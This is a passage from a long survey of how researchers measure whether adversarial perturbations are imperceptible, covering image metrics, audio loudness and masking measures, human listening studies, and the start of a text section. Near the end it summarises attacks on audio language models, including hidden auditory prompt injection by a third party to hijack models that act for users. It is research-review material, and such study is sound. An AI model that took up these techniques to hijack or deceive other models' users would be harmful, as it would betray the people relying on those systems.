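Training with LPIPS nearly doubled the average accuracy against unseen attacks. The resulting model outperformed the one trained on all four attacks and took about a quarter of the time to train. It even resisted warping better than a model trained only on warping (64.5% against 53.9%). On ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's categories, the best LPIPS-trained model classified 32.5% of images correctly under every one of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for the best model trained on a single pixel norm.

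Despite these gains, on CIFAR-10 the LPIPS-trained model was about 15 percentage points less accurate than the L∞-trained one on unaltered pictures, and about 20 points less accurate under the L∞ attack. It also remained weak within its own threat model, where the Lagrangian attack cut its accuracy to 9.8%.

### A measure that an attacker can fool

LPIPS computes the distance between two images from the activations of an image classifier, the kind of model that adversarial examples fool, so critics object that the approach is circular. If a tiny perturbation can change the classifier's label, it can presumably change the distance too. An attacker could then give an invisible change a large LPIPS distance, or a visible change a small one. A defence trained only on changes within an LPIPS limit is not trained on the invisible changes that exceed it.

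Ghildyal and Liu tested this on 12,227 BAPPS examples in which all the human judges had chosen the same patch as closer to the reference. They altered that patch until the metric ranked the other one closer. Their simplest attack used the fast gradient sign method, raising the perturbation limit in steps of 0.0001 until the ranking flipped. Every metric they studied, including hand-written formulas, was vulnerable to such small changes. They also warped patches to fool LPIPS and found that the same patches could fool other metrics whose workings the attack had not used. The objection therefore applies to more than neural networks, although their gradients make such attacks easy.

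In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) tried to increase LPIPS directly by searching for the perturbation that moved the network's features furthest while changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. Nearly every perturbed ImageNet-100 test image had an LPIPS above 0.5, which they treat as the point where people can see a difference, citing Laidlaw's group.

Calling a pixel change of 0.05 "nearly imperceptible" is too generous. It is nearly 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and people in Laidlaw's study already noticed L∞ changes of 8 steps in 39% of pairs. The threshold of 0.5 is also doubtful, because people called only 9% or 27% of pairs different at that limit, depending on the attack. The experiment still shows that an attacker can raise the metric sharply with a limited pixel change.

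### Making the measure robust

In response, the same group proposed R-LPIPS, which keeps the LPIPS formula but learns the weights by adversarial training. At each step, an attack perturbs one of the two distorted patches to make the metric mispredict which one people chose, and training adjusts the weights to predict the choice despite the perturbation. On patches that neural networks had distorted, attacks of 8/255 lowered ordinary LPIPS's score from 83.5% to 70.0% and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 75.2%.

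Ghazanfari and colleagues then used R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS to limit the size of attacks on the defence trained with LPIPS. At a limit of 0.5, the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Lagrangian attack fell from 9.8% with LPIPS to 0.2% with R-LPIPS. But R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS for the perturbations that fool LPIPS, so the same limit may permit larger changes, which could explain part of the drop.

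In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measure similarity with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns each picture into a vector, and the distance between two pictures is √(1 − s), where s is the cosine similarity of their vectors (1 when they point the same way). The researchers adversarially trained CLIP on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255, then tested it on two datasets of human similarity judgements, BAPPS and NIGHTS. NIGHTS uses larger synthetic pictures that differ in such things as pose, colour and the number of objects.

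The attack perturbed the reference image by up to 4/255 to make the metric's choice wrong. The table shows how often each metric's choices matched people's. DreamSim combines three networks fitted to NIGHTS, a dataset of human similarity judgments.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
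| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

R-LPIPS did far worse in this test than in its own paper, even though the attacker's budget was half as large. The tests differed in which picture the attacker changed and how the attack searched. The newer attack ran for 100 steps and directly tried to make the metric choose wrongly. As with defended classifiers, a score under one attack is only an upper limit on robustness.

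Robust CLIP is a large improvement. It matched human judgments more often than ordinary CLIP even on unaltered pictures, where adversarial training usually reduces performance. Croce and colleagues suggest that this training suppresses features with little meaning and strengthens those that people also use, such as shape. On BAPPS, however, an attacker could still make the metric contradict human judgments in almost three-quarters of cases.

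Image filtering is one practical use for a perceptual metric that resists attack. Croce and colleagues built a detector for sexual images that gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. With DreamSim as the distance, the detector recognised 95.6% of unsafe pictures before an attack of size 8/255 and 5.4% after it. With a version of robust CLIP that stays closer to the original model, it recognised 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after.

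Croce and colleagues trained their metric to resist small L∞ changes and tested it against L∞ and L2 changes. This is still circular, because the metric's robustness is defined using the pixel norms that perceptual metrics were meant to replace.

### Robust networks and human categories

A network that is robust to small changes does not necessarily match human perception. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this for classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet models and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed. For each picture, ten of the study's 60 participants chose between the two models' labels.

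Each of the four models matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures made to set it against another model. The majority answer of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models' overall average had to be 50%, because one of the two disagreeing models must match each choice, but an individual model could have stood out, and none did. In a simulation, a model that shared people's categories scored about 86% on the same test.

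Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that they had not used to create the pictures. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these models did not agree with participants measurably more often.

The study tested labels rather than distances, so it doesn't contradict the good results of robust CLIP on NIGHTS. But adversarial training constrains a network only near its training images, so a robust metric still needs to be compared with human judgments on the kinds of change it will measure.

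### Asking people about unrestricted attacks

Attacks with no pixel limit depend most on such comparisons, because no norm provides evidence that their changes are hard to see. Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER to test these attacks and recruited 346 people to judge six of them. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and NCF recolour separate regions. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

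Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, shown in random order, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

The natural way to analyse such ratings is to test whether the two averages differ. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that an attack is imperceptible, because the test can miss a real difference when the study is small or the ratings are erratic. Suppose a few people rate some pictures on a five-point scale, and the likely range for the gap between the averages runs from −0.3 to 1.3. The difference isn't significant because the range includes zero, but the range also includes gaps of more than one point. An author who treated a non-significant result as proof of imperceptibility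 would be more likely to call an attack imperceptible if the study was small or the ratings were erratic.

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than a chosen margin, here 0.2 points, so the evidence must show that the attack keeps them closer than that. One test must rule out that unaltered pictures score more than 0.2 points higher, and a second must rule out that altered pictures do. At the usual 5% significance level, both tests pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. An interval from 0.02 to 0.14 would pass even though it shows a real difference, because the difference is too small to matter under the chosen margin.

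Fazlija and colleagues chose the margin by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. The average rating of unaltered pictures varied by up to about 0.2 in either direction across groups. This variation measures how noisy the ratings are, which isn't quite the same as how large a difference would make a guard or a moderator suspicious. Every gap was more than five times the margin, so the choice did not affect the outcome.

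| Attack | Fooled the model | Altered pictures | Unaltered pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The gaps were large enough to leave little doubt that people can see a difference, though failing the test does not by itself prove it. A seventh attack, tested later on another 50 people, also failed, with a gap of about 1.0.

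The attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, which probably required larger changes than an ordinary network would. Participants were also looking for edits, because the study's advertised title was a question about how well they could detect modified images. The results don't show that a casual viewer would notice the changes, but they contradict earlier claims that these attacks are imperceptible.

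The ratings measure how suspicious an image looks rather than its closeness to the original. ACA had the second-smallest gap, even though its images only vaguely resemble the original photographs.

### Automated scores against the ratings

Fazlija and colleagues also scored the attacks with eight automated measures, most of which compare the whole set of altered pictures with the whole set of real ones. For each measure, the best attack received five points and the worst none. The table lists the attacks from least to most visible and adds the share of altered pictures that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated as modified.

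| Attack | Gap in human ratings | Automated points, out of 40 | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 17 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 1.87 | 11 | 61.4% |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 21 | 89.1% |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 21 | 88.7% |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 19 | 90.2% |
| NCF | 2.72 | 31 | 94.7% |

NCF scored best by a wide margin on the automated measures, though people found it the easiest to spot. This may be partly because one of the measures, the Fréchet distance, tends to be larger for small sets of images, and NCF produced about 2,700 successful images while AdvPP produced about 240. Whatever the cause, an author who used the combined score to find the least noticeable attack would have chosen the wrong one.

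Measures that compare each altered picture with its own original did only slightly better. Of the 15 the researchers tried, including SSIM and LPIPS, TOPIQ matched the ratings best. Its rank correlation with the ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

These measures correlate weakly with the ratings partly because they estimate the distance from an original that the participants never saw. Some attacks also had few ratings, with fewer than two per picture for NCF, and noisy ratings keep any correlation low. But TOPIQ's correlation was only 0.10 even for AdvPP, which had about ten ratings per picture.

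GPT-4o worked well as a first screen for four of the attacks and accepted 95.8% of unaltered pictures. Checking the full set of 2,966 pictures would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people. But GPT-4o failed to flag most of AdvPP's pictures and more than a third of ACA's. These two attacks had the smallest gaps in human ratings, so GPT-4o was least reliable on the attacks that came closest to passing. A low rating from such a screen is a good reason to drop a claim of imperceptibility, but a high rating isn't enough to show that the changes are imperceptible.

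### What an author can claim from a score

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) shows how to report such scores without overstating them. It is a collection of 216,000 adversarial pictures for testing software that detects AI-generated images. It uses three L∞ budgets, and the researchers measured how far the pictures lie from their originals.

| Budget | Average LPIPS (lower is closer) | Average SSIM (higher is closer) |
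|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

These numbers show that measured distortion grows with the budget and is lowest at 8/255. They could also be used to compare two attacks on the same pictures, provided both are scored with the same version of the metric. They don't show that the changes to any of the pictures are imperceptible, and Eddoubi and colleagues explicitly decline to claim this. The LPIPS scores at 8/255 also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.07, almost as large as the average.

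A fixed LPIPS threshold for visibility would be misleading here. RAID perturbations at 32/255 have an average LPIPS of 0.40, so a threshold of 0.5 would class a typical one as invisible, yet Elsayed and colleagues chose that same pixel budget because it was large enough to notice. To call the perturbations imperceptible, an author would have to set a margin for "no difference" and then show the images to people.

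## Measuring similarity in audio

A digital recording, like a digital photograph, is a list of numbers. Each number, called a sample, represents the air pressure at the microphone at one moment, and samples are taken at regular intervals. Speech recognition software usually works with 16,000 samples a second, each a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767, so a five-second sentence is a list of 80,000 numbers. As with pixels, an attacker can treat these values as continuous.

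The norms used for images carried over to audio with little effort. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked a speech-to-text program. They noted that most image researchers had settled on Lp norms, usually L∞, and followed the same convention. They accepted that this might measure distortion imperfectly, but expected any small enough perturbation to be imperceptible.

### Peak levels and noise ratios

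A limit on how far each sample may move means little by itself, because a change of 200 steps is large in a whisper and small in a shout. Carlini and Wagner therefore compared the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording:

dB(x) = 20 × log₁₀(largest |xᵢ|)

dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

Decibels are logarithmic, so the ratio between the perturbation's peak and the recording's peak becomes a difference in decibels. A perturbation whose peak is a tenth of the recording's scores −20 dB, and one whose peak is a hundredth scores −40 dB. The average in their experiments was −31 dB, about 1/35 of the recording's peak, and 95% of the scores fell between −15 and −45 dB. They compare −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking, but people can hear that background noise once the talking stops.

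The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is older and more common in audio engineering. It compares power, the average of the squared samples, instead of peaks:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of x ÷ power of δ)

A higher SNR means less added noise, as does a lower peak measure. Both are ratios of norms expressed in decibels, with the peak measure using the L∞ norm and the SNR using the L2 norm.

Neither measure depends on where in the recording the perturbation falls. For example, a two-second clip might have speech in the first second and a pause in the second. The speech peaks at 20,000 and has a typical (root-mean-square) value of 2,000, while the room noise in the pause has a typical value of 20. Someone then adds one second of hiss with a peak of 200 and a typical value of 100.

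| Where the hiss falls | Peak measure | SNR of the whole clip | SNR during the hiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the speech | −40 dB | 26 dB | 26 dB |
| In the pause | −40 dB | 26 dB | −14 dB |

The first two scores are the same whether the hiss is under the speech or in the pause. It may be hard to hear under the speech, but in the pause it is five times as strong as the room noise and anyone would notice it.

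Segmental SNR partly solves this problem by splitting the recording into short segments, computing the SNR of each and averaging the results. If the hiss in the example lasts both seconds, the ordinary SNR is 23 dB, but the average of the two one-second SNRs is only 6 dB. In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) used 16-millisecond segments and still treated the result as a rough approximation of what people hear. Music scored better than speech or birdsong because its energy varies more, although the altered clips sounded about equally distorted.

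### Testing the −32 dB convention

Early papers on speech recognition treated peak scores below −32 dB as acceptable. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested this convention on one-second recordings of spoken commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left". Each perturbation was a single sound that fooled the model when added to many different recordings of the same command. For every command the average score was below −40 dB, and about 90% or more of the clips met the −32 dB limit.

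*On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* measures distortion separately in the background and the spoken part, which it defines as the continuous stretch holding about 95% of the clip's energy. It compares average as well as peak amplitudes. In the background, the average-based score was above −20 dB in about half of the clips. On the paper's web page, one clip scores −35 dB by the conventional measure and −8 dB by the proposed one, while another scores −30 dB and −13 dB. The second clip is therefore more distorted by the conventional measure, but less distorted by the proposed one.

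Eighteen people took part in an ABX listening test, with 36 trials for each of three levels of loudness. In an ABX trial, a listener hears the clean and perturbed clips in either order, then hears one of them again and says which of the two it was. Guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%.

| Loudness of the original clip | Correct ABX answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85% to 99% |
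| Medium | 91.7% | 78% to 98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38% to 72% |

Vadillo and Santana's conclusion that people cannot tell the loud clips apart is stronger than the data support. If listeners guess whenever they hear no difference, a true rate of 72% would mean they heard a difference in 44% of trials. Only six people judged the loud clips, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the interval shows.

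Some of the quiet clips may have missed the −32 dB limit, because adding the same sound to a quieter recording gives a worse score by the conventional measure too. Perturbations made for one recording at a time can also be much weaker than those in the test, and when the researchers first tried that kind, they judged them "undoubtedly imperceptible". The test shows that −32 dB is not a safe limit for every kind of perturbation, but not that everything near the limit is audible.

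A journal version by the same two researchers, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), reached the same conclusion with 36 listeners. In the University of the Basque Country's *How to fool audio models for AI*, Vadillo says the problem remains open and different types of audio will probably need different metrics.

### Masking

Hearing research offers a better starting point than peaks. A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency, which is called frequency masking, or close in time, which is called temporal masking. The ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover after a loud sound, and a weaker masking effect occurs just before the sound begins. MP3 compression relies on masking to discard parts of a recording without listeners noticing.

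Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression and used them to limit perturbations. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, developed a related method. Their calculation of the threshold has five steps:

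1. Cut the recording into short overlapping frames. Each lasts 128 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 32 milliseconds.
2. Compute the spectrum of each frame, which gives the energy at each frequency in decibels. A file doesn't determine how loudly someone will play it, so the calculation sets the strongest component at 96 dB.
3. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that people could hear in silence and that are the strongest within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into about 24 bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.
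4. Estimate how far each masker raises the hearing threshold at the frequencies around it. The effect fades with distance, and it fades more slowly towards higher frequencies.
5. Combine these effects with the threshold in silence. The result, θ(k), is the level below which added sound at frequency k should be inaudible.

If p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, on the same decibel scale, the penalty for a frame is

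average over all k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 40, 35 and 10 dB, and the perturbation has levels of 30, 38 and 20 dB. It exceeds the thresholds by 0, 3 and 10 dB, an average of 4.3 dB. The 30 dB component adds nothing to this average because a loud vowel masks it, while the weaker 20 dB component adds the most. In an SNR, the 30 dB component would contribute ten times as much noise power as the 20 dB one.

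Schönherr and colleagues also used the average excess over the threshold as a score, which the table compares with SNR. The first column shows how far the attack could exceed the thresholds.

| Allowance | Average excess for speech | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds used | 10.11 dB | 15.88 dB |
| 40 dB | 6.53 dB | 17.93 dB |
| 20 dB | 5.49 dB | 21.76 dB |
| 0 dB | 3.05 dB | 19.38 dB |

An allowance of 20 dB gives the highest SNR, but 0 dB gives the smallest excess over the threshold, and listeners rated the 0 dB clips slightly higher. The ratings are weak evidence, because only the difference between 0 and 40 dB was statistically significant. The SNRs cover only successful attacks.

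Even when no excess over the masking threshold was allowed, the perturbation exceeded it by about 3 dB on average. Both methods use the threshold to guide the search but don't strictly forbid audible changes, so parts of a perturbation "shaped by masking" can still lie above the threshold.

The threshold is an estimate. A 128-millisecond frame can contain the end of a pause and the start of a word, and its spectrum doesn't show whether the perturbation comes before the word or during it. Someone who turns up the volume may hear sounds that fall below the model's threshold for hearing in silence. Qin and colleagues also treat every masker as a pure tone. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) distinguishes tones from noise-like sounds, which mask other sounds differently.

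### Scores built for speech quality

Engineers had measures for comparing two versions of a recording long before anyone attacked speech recognition, and research on audio attacks uses three of them.

Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) became an international standard in 2001 for testing telephone networks and speech compression without recruiting listeners. It aligns the original and received speech in time, evens out their volume, and converts both into estimated loudness in frequency bands like those of the ear. It then uses the differences to compute a score between −0.5 and 4.5, which predicts the average rating listeners would give the overall quality.

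Short-Time Objective Intelligibility (STOI), designed to test processing such as noise reduction, predicts how well people will understand speech. It splits the original and altered recordings into 15 frequency bands and compares how the level in each band rises and falls over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. The score is the average correlation between these patterns and is close to 1 when they match.

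Mel-cepstral distortion is common in speech synthesis and voice conversion, where researchers want to know how close an artificial voice comes to a recording of a person saying the same words. A short list of numbers, c₁, c₂ and so on, describes the broad shape of the spectrum in each frame. The distortion of a frame is

(10 / ln 10) × √(2 × Σ (c_d − c′_d)²)

and the score is the average over all frames. If a single number differs by 0.5, the distortion is about 3.1 dB. The formula usually leaves out c₀, which describes the overall level.

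None of these scores predicts whether a listener can detect a change. People may hear a faint click on a telephone line and still rate the call almost as highly. Speech can also be intelligible through an obvious hiss. STOI discards frames in which the original is more than 40 dB quieter than its loudest frame, so the hiss in the pause of the two-second clip would not affect the score. Because mel-cepstral distortion is averaged over the recording, a short disturbance may barely change it. All three measures were designed for speech, so they may be unreliable for music or birdsong.

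A high PESQ score is evidence that the speech still sounds good, and a high STOI score is evidence that people can still understand it. To use either score as evidence that a perturbation is inaudible, researchers would first have to find the score at which listeners start to detect that kind of perturbation.

Attackers can also fool neural networks that predict audio quality, just as they can fool learned image metrics. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) fooled a network that rates speech without comparing it to a clean original. Adversarial training cut the errors to less than half. To check that the perturbations were inaudible, the researchers used human listeners instead of another score. They played 30 pairs of clips, nine of them identical, to 35 people and asked whether they heard any difference, with no limit on time or replays.

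### Can people still understand the words?

The clearest agreement among listening tests is that perturbations leave speech intelligible. Participants in *SirenAttack* (2019) recognised the command in 93.5% of clean clips and 92% of altered ones. In Vadillo and Santana's study, people misheard four adversarial clips and nine clean ones. However, 38.5% of the *SirenAttack* participants called the altered clips a little noisy, and another 10.5% called them noisy. These answers suggest that about half heard the perturbation, although the paper concludes that the attack is stealthy.

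Schönherr and colleagues used longer sentences from the Wall Street Journal. They put 22 people in a soundproofed chamber with headphones and asked them to type what they heard. The word error rate is the number of words a listener replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct text. It was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the adversarial versions.

Audio raises the question of whether people can hear the attacker's hidden message, an issue that hardly comes up with photographs. In the typing test, the only words listeners wrote down from the hidden sentences were short, common ones that were also in the original speech. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), Yakura and Sakuma played each of six clips to 25 people and finally gave them eight phrases to choose from. For five of the clips, only one or two people picked the right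 phrase, while guessing would produce about three. They conclude that the clips "sound like mere noise" and are almost unnoticeable. The test supports the first claim better than the second, because listeners can miss the message and still notice the noise.

### Can people hear the noise?

Qin and colleagues designed three detection tests that differ in how much help the listener gets. They recruited 80 people online and gave each person 20 tasks from one of the tests. Participants wore headphones and could replay the clips. The researchers excluded three people who got obvious control questions wrong.

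In the first test, people heard one clip and said whether it had any background noise. In the second, they heard two versions and chose the more natural one. In the third, they said whether two clips were identical. The researchers repeated all three tests with "robust" clips, which must also work when simulated room echoes are added.

| Clips | Noise heard in a single clip | Original preferred to this clip | Judged different from the original |
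|---|---|---|---|
| First study: originals | 19% | – | 15% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 66% | 82% | 76% |
| Shaped by masking | 23% | 66% | 24% |
| Second study: originals | 6% | – | – |
| Robust | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Robust and shaped by masking | 83% | 89% | 71% |

Masking made noise much less noticeable in the first study. In their abstract, Carlini and Wagner describe their altered recordings as "over 99.9% similar" to the originals, but people heard noise in two-thirds of them. For clips shaped by masking, the rate was only four percentage points higher than for the originals. The difference was not statistically significant, but as with the image ratings, that doesn't show the clips are equivalent to the originals. In the second test, people preferred the original 66% of the time. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard a difference in about a third of the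 pairs.

The share of original clips that people called noisy fell from 19% in the first study to 6% in the second. Qin and colleagues think that hearing obviously distorted clips made the clean ones sound cleaner by comparison. If so, the percentages depend partly on which other clips are in the test.

Ettenhofer et al. asked 25 colleagues and friends similar questions in an online survey. Participants could use headphones or loudspeakers. "Baseline" is a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The last column shows how listeners ranked the four altered versions of a clip by quality, with 1 as the best.

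| Clips | SNR | Rated clean | Judged identical to the original | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | 82% | 90% | – |
| Baseline | 22.74 dB | 14% | 0% | 2.58 |
| Robust | 15.64 dB | 2% | Not tested | 3.68 |
| Shaped by masking | 7.06 dB | 36% | 44% | 1.18 |
| Robust and shaped by masking | 3.60 dB | 6% | 0% | 2.56 |

An SNR gap of 15.7 dB means that the masked perturbations had about 37 times as much power as the baseline ones, relative to the speech. Listeners nevertheless ranked them best by a wide margin and called them clean more than twice as often. Anyone who used SNR to choose the least noticeable attack would have picked the baseline. (The paper's abstract says that masking improved the SNR, but its own results show the opposite.)

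Still, 36% is far below the 82% for originals. When listeners had to pick the original from a pair, they were right 80% of the time, whether the other clip was the baseline or the masked version. Each listener judged only two clips of each kind, so the percentages are rough. The survey's audio player also showed a small picture of each sound wave, which might have helped listeners identify the original in some pairs.

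The masked clips did worse here than in Qin's first study, where people heard noise in only 23% of them. The two studies used different recognisers and audio, and Ettenhofer's group asked about artifacts and manipulations as well as noise. The studies don't show which of these differences mattered.

### Ratings and listening conditions

Some researchers have listeners rate how good a clip sounds instead of testing whether they can detect a change. In the MUSHRA test, a standard method in audio engineering, listeners compare several versions of a recording with the original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately poor one, called the anchor. Researchers exclude anyone who often fails to recognise the hidden copy.

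Schönherr and colleagues ran this MUSHRA test in their soundproofed chamber with 30 people and excluded three. The anchor was an adversarial clip made without hearing thresholds. Listeners rated the clips made with thresholds higher than the anchor, but usually below the original, which almost always got 100. The exception was a recording of birds, where the altered versions often scored above 80. Vadillo and Santana point out that MUSHRA is meant for intermediate quality, and that other tests exist for small impairments. A rating of 90 could come from a listener who heard a slight flaw or from one who heard none and marked down a clip at random.

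Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on audio without its inaudible parts, so that an attacker would have to make audible changes. In a MUSHRA listening test with 355 people recruited online, the version of the clip explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. These figures are strong evidence that listeners heard large differences between the versions. Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings, so equipment had a small effect even when the differences were large.

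Equipment and surroundings matter more when a study has to show that people can't hear a perturbation, because poor speakers or a noisy room can hide a faint hiss. *SirenAttack* could only ask its online participants to find a quiet place. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that a claim of imperceptibility requires a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones, so its own online study tests only the weaker requirement that the clips be plausible. An online result like Qin's 83% is convincing evidence that people can hear a perturbation despite such conditions, but a low figure is weaker evidence that they can't.

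### Playing the sound through a loudspeaker

All the scores so far compare two files, but when someone plays a recording aloud, the loudspeaker and microphone alter the sound and the walls reflect it. *Imperio* (2019) describes the path through the room as a convolution with the room impulse response, the pattern of echoes that a single sharp click would produce. In this model, each sample of the received sound is a weighted sum of the current and earlier samples of the file.

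Qin's results suggest that a perturbation must usually be stronger to survive these changes. In simulated rooms, the clips shaped only by masking never produced the attacker's sentence. The robust clips succeeded 63% of the time, but everyone heard noise in them. Shaping the robust clips by masking lowered the share in which people heard noise to 83%, but also lowered the success rate to 50%. Qin and colleagues note a similar trade-off in images, where physical attacks need over 16 times as much distortion. In one of Yakura and Sakuma's examples, according to Qin's group, the perturbation was larger than the original sound.

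Qin and colleagues argue that a masking threshold computed from the audio file remains useful when the audio is played in a room, because the room strengthens or weakens speech and perturbation by the same factor at each frequency and so keeps the gap in decibels roughly the same. This holds best when the masker and the perturbation share a frequency. If the room weakens the masker but not a neighbouring frequency, the threshold at that neighbouring frequency drops and a perturbation there may become audible. Background noise in the room helps the attacker, because it can cover sounds that a listener would hear through headphones.

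Simulated rooms may also overstate how often attacks succeed. Ettenhofer and colleagues played their clips in a small office. With the microphone 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker, no recording produced the exact target phrase, although many had succeeded in simulation. After the researchers matched the simulated echoes more closely to the office, 8.4% succeeded. Four years earlier, Ruhr-Universität Bochum had announced in *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019) that such attacks "work perfectly well over the air". The two groups attacked different systems in different rooms, so the later result doesn't refute the earlier one, but a success rate measured in one room is a poor guide to the rate in another.

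In both Qin's and Ettenhofer's studies, listeners judged the files on their own equipment rather than hearing them in the room where the attack would take place. The single-clip question comes closest to what a bystander in that room would face, and the robust clips did badly on it even with masking.

### Audio language models

Since 2025, much of the work on audio attacks has moved to audio language models, which respond to sound as well as text. Some can also act for the user, for example by sending an email. Studies of attacks on these models have partly returned to the methods used in 2018 to measure similarity.

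In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) limit the noise to an L∞ norm of 0.01 or 0.1, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. For speech that peaks at 0.3, these limits are about −30 dB and −10 dB by Carlini and Wagner's measure. Both allow louder noise than the old −32 dB convention, and the larger limit allows noise that peaks at a third of the speech's peak.

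In one of the paper's experiments, the noise is the model's entire input. There is no original recording to compare it with, so the budget limits how loud the noise can be but doesn't measure similarity. Another experiment adds noise to spoken sentences and reports three results: the word error rate of the model's transcript, its perplexity (how improbable the output is under the model) and the attack success rate, which is derived from perplexity. A comparison with random noise of similar size shows that the pattern of the noise affects the model's output. All three results describe that output, so they can't support the paper's description of the noise as stealthy, which would need evidence from listeners.

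In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the attack as one that makes the model behave as the attacker wants while keeping the perceptual similarity between the altered and original audio above a set threshold. They class one of the nine earlier attacks they compare as partly imperceptible and the rest as perceptible. Earlier work paid little attention to similarity, they explain, because the attacker in a jailbreak, an attempt to make a model break its safety rules, is normally the user and has nobody to hide from. Their own attacker is a third party who tampers with a recording that the user then plays or uploads, so a suspicious noise could give the attack away.

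Chen and colleagues want the changes to pass for natural reverberation, the echo of an ordinary room, which makes it harder to choose a measure. Reverberation alters samples throughout a recording and can produce a poor SNR, yet a listener who hears only the altered version may take it for a recording made in a large room. The same listener would probably notice the echo at once in an ABX trial against the original, so such audio could be non-suspicious but still distinguishable from the original.

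## Measuring similarity in text

The smallest edit to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a whole character, so anyone comparing the two versions can find it, whereas a hiss added to a recording can be too faint to hear. Morris and colleagues say that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. The main exception is text that a computer stores differently but displays the same way. A small edit to text can also change far more than a small change to a pixel value can, because one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence.

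The norms used for images carry over badly to text. Wang and colleagues point out that L0 resembles a count of changed words, but two edits with the same count can have different effects, with one preserving the meaning and the other reversing it. L2 and L∞ measure numerical differences, so they can't be applied to words until a model represents the words as numbers. If a misspelled word is missing from the model's vocabulary, L∞ is hard to calculate.

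Deleting "not" from the review "the film was not good" reverses its meaning, while rewriting it as "that movie was poor" keeps nearly the same meaning in different words. The table compares each version with the original.

| Measure | "the film was good" | "that movie was poor" |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 4 | 13 |
| Words changed, out of 5 | 1 (20%) | 4 (80%) |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.80 | 0.13 |

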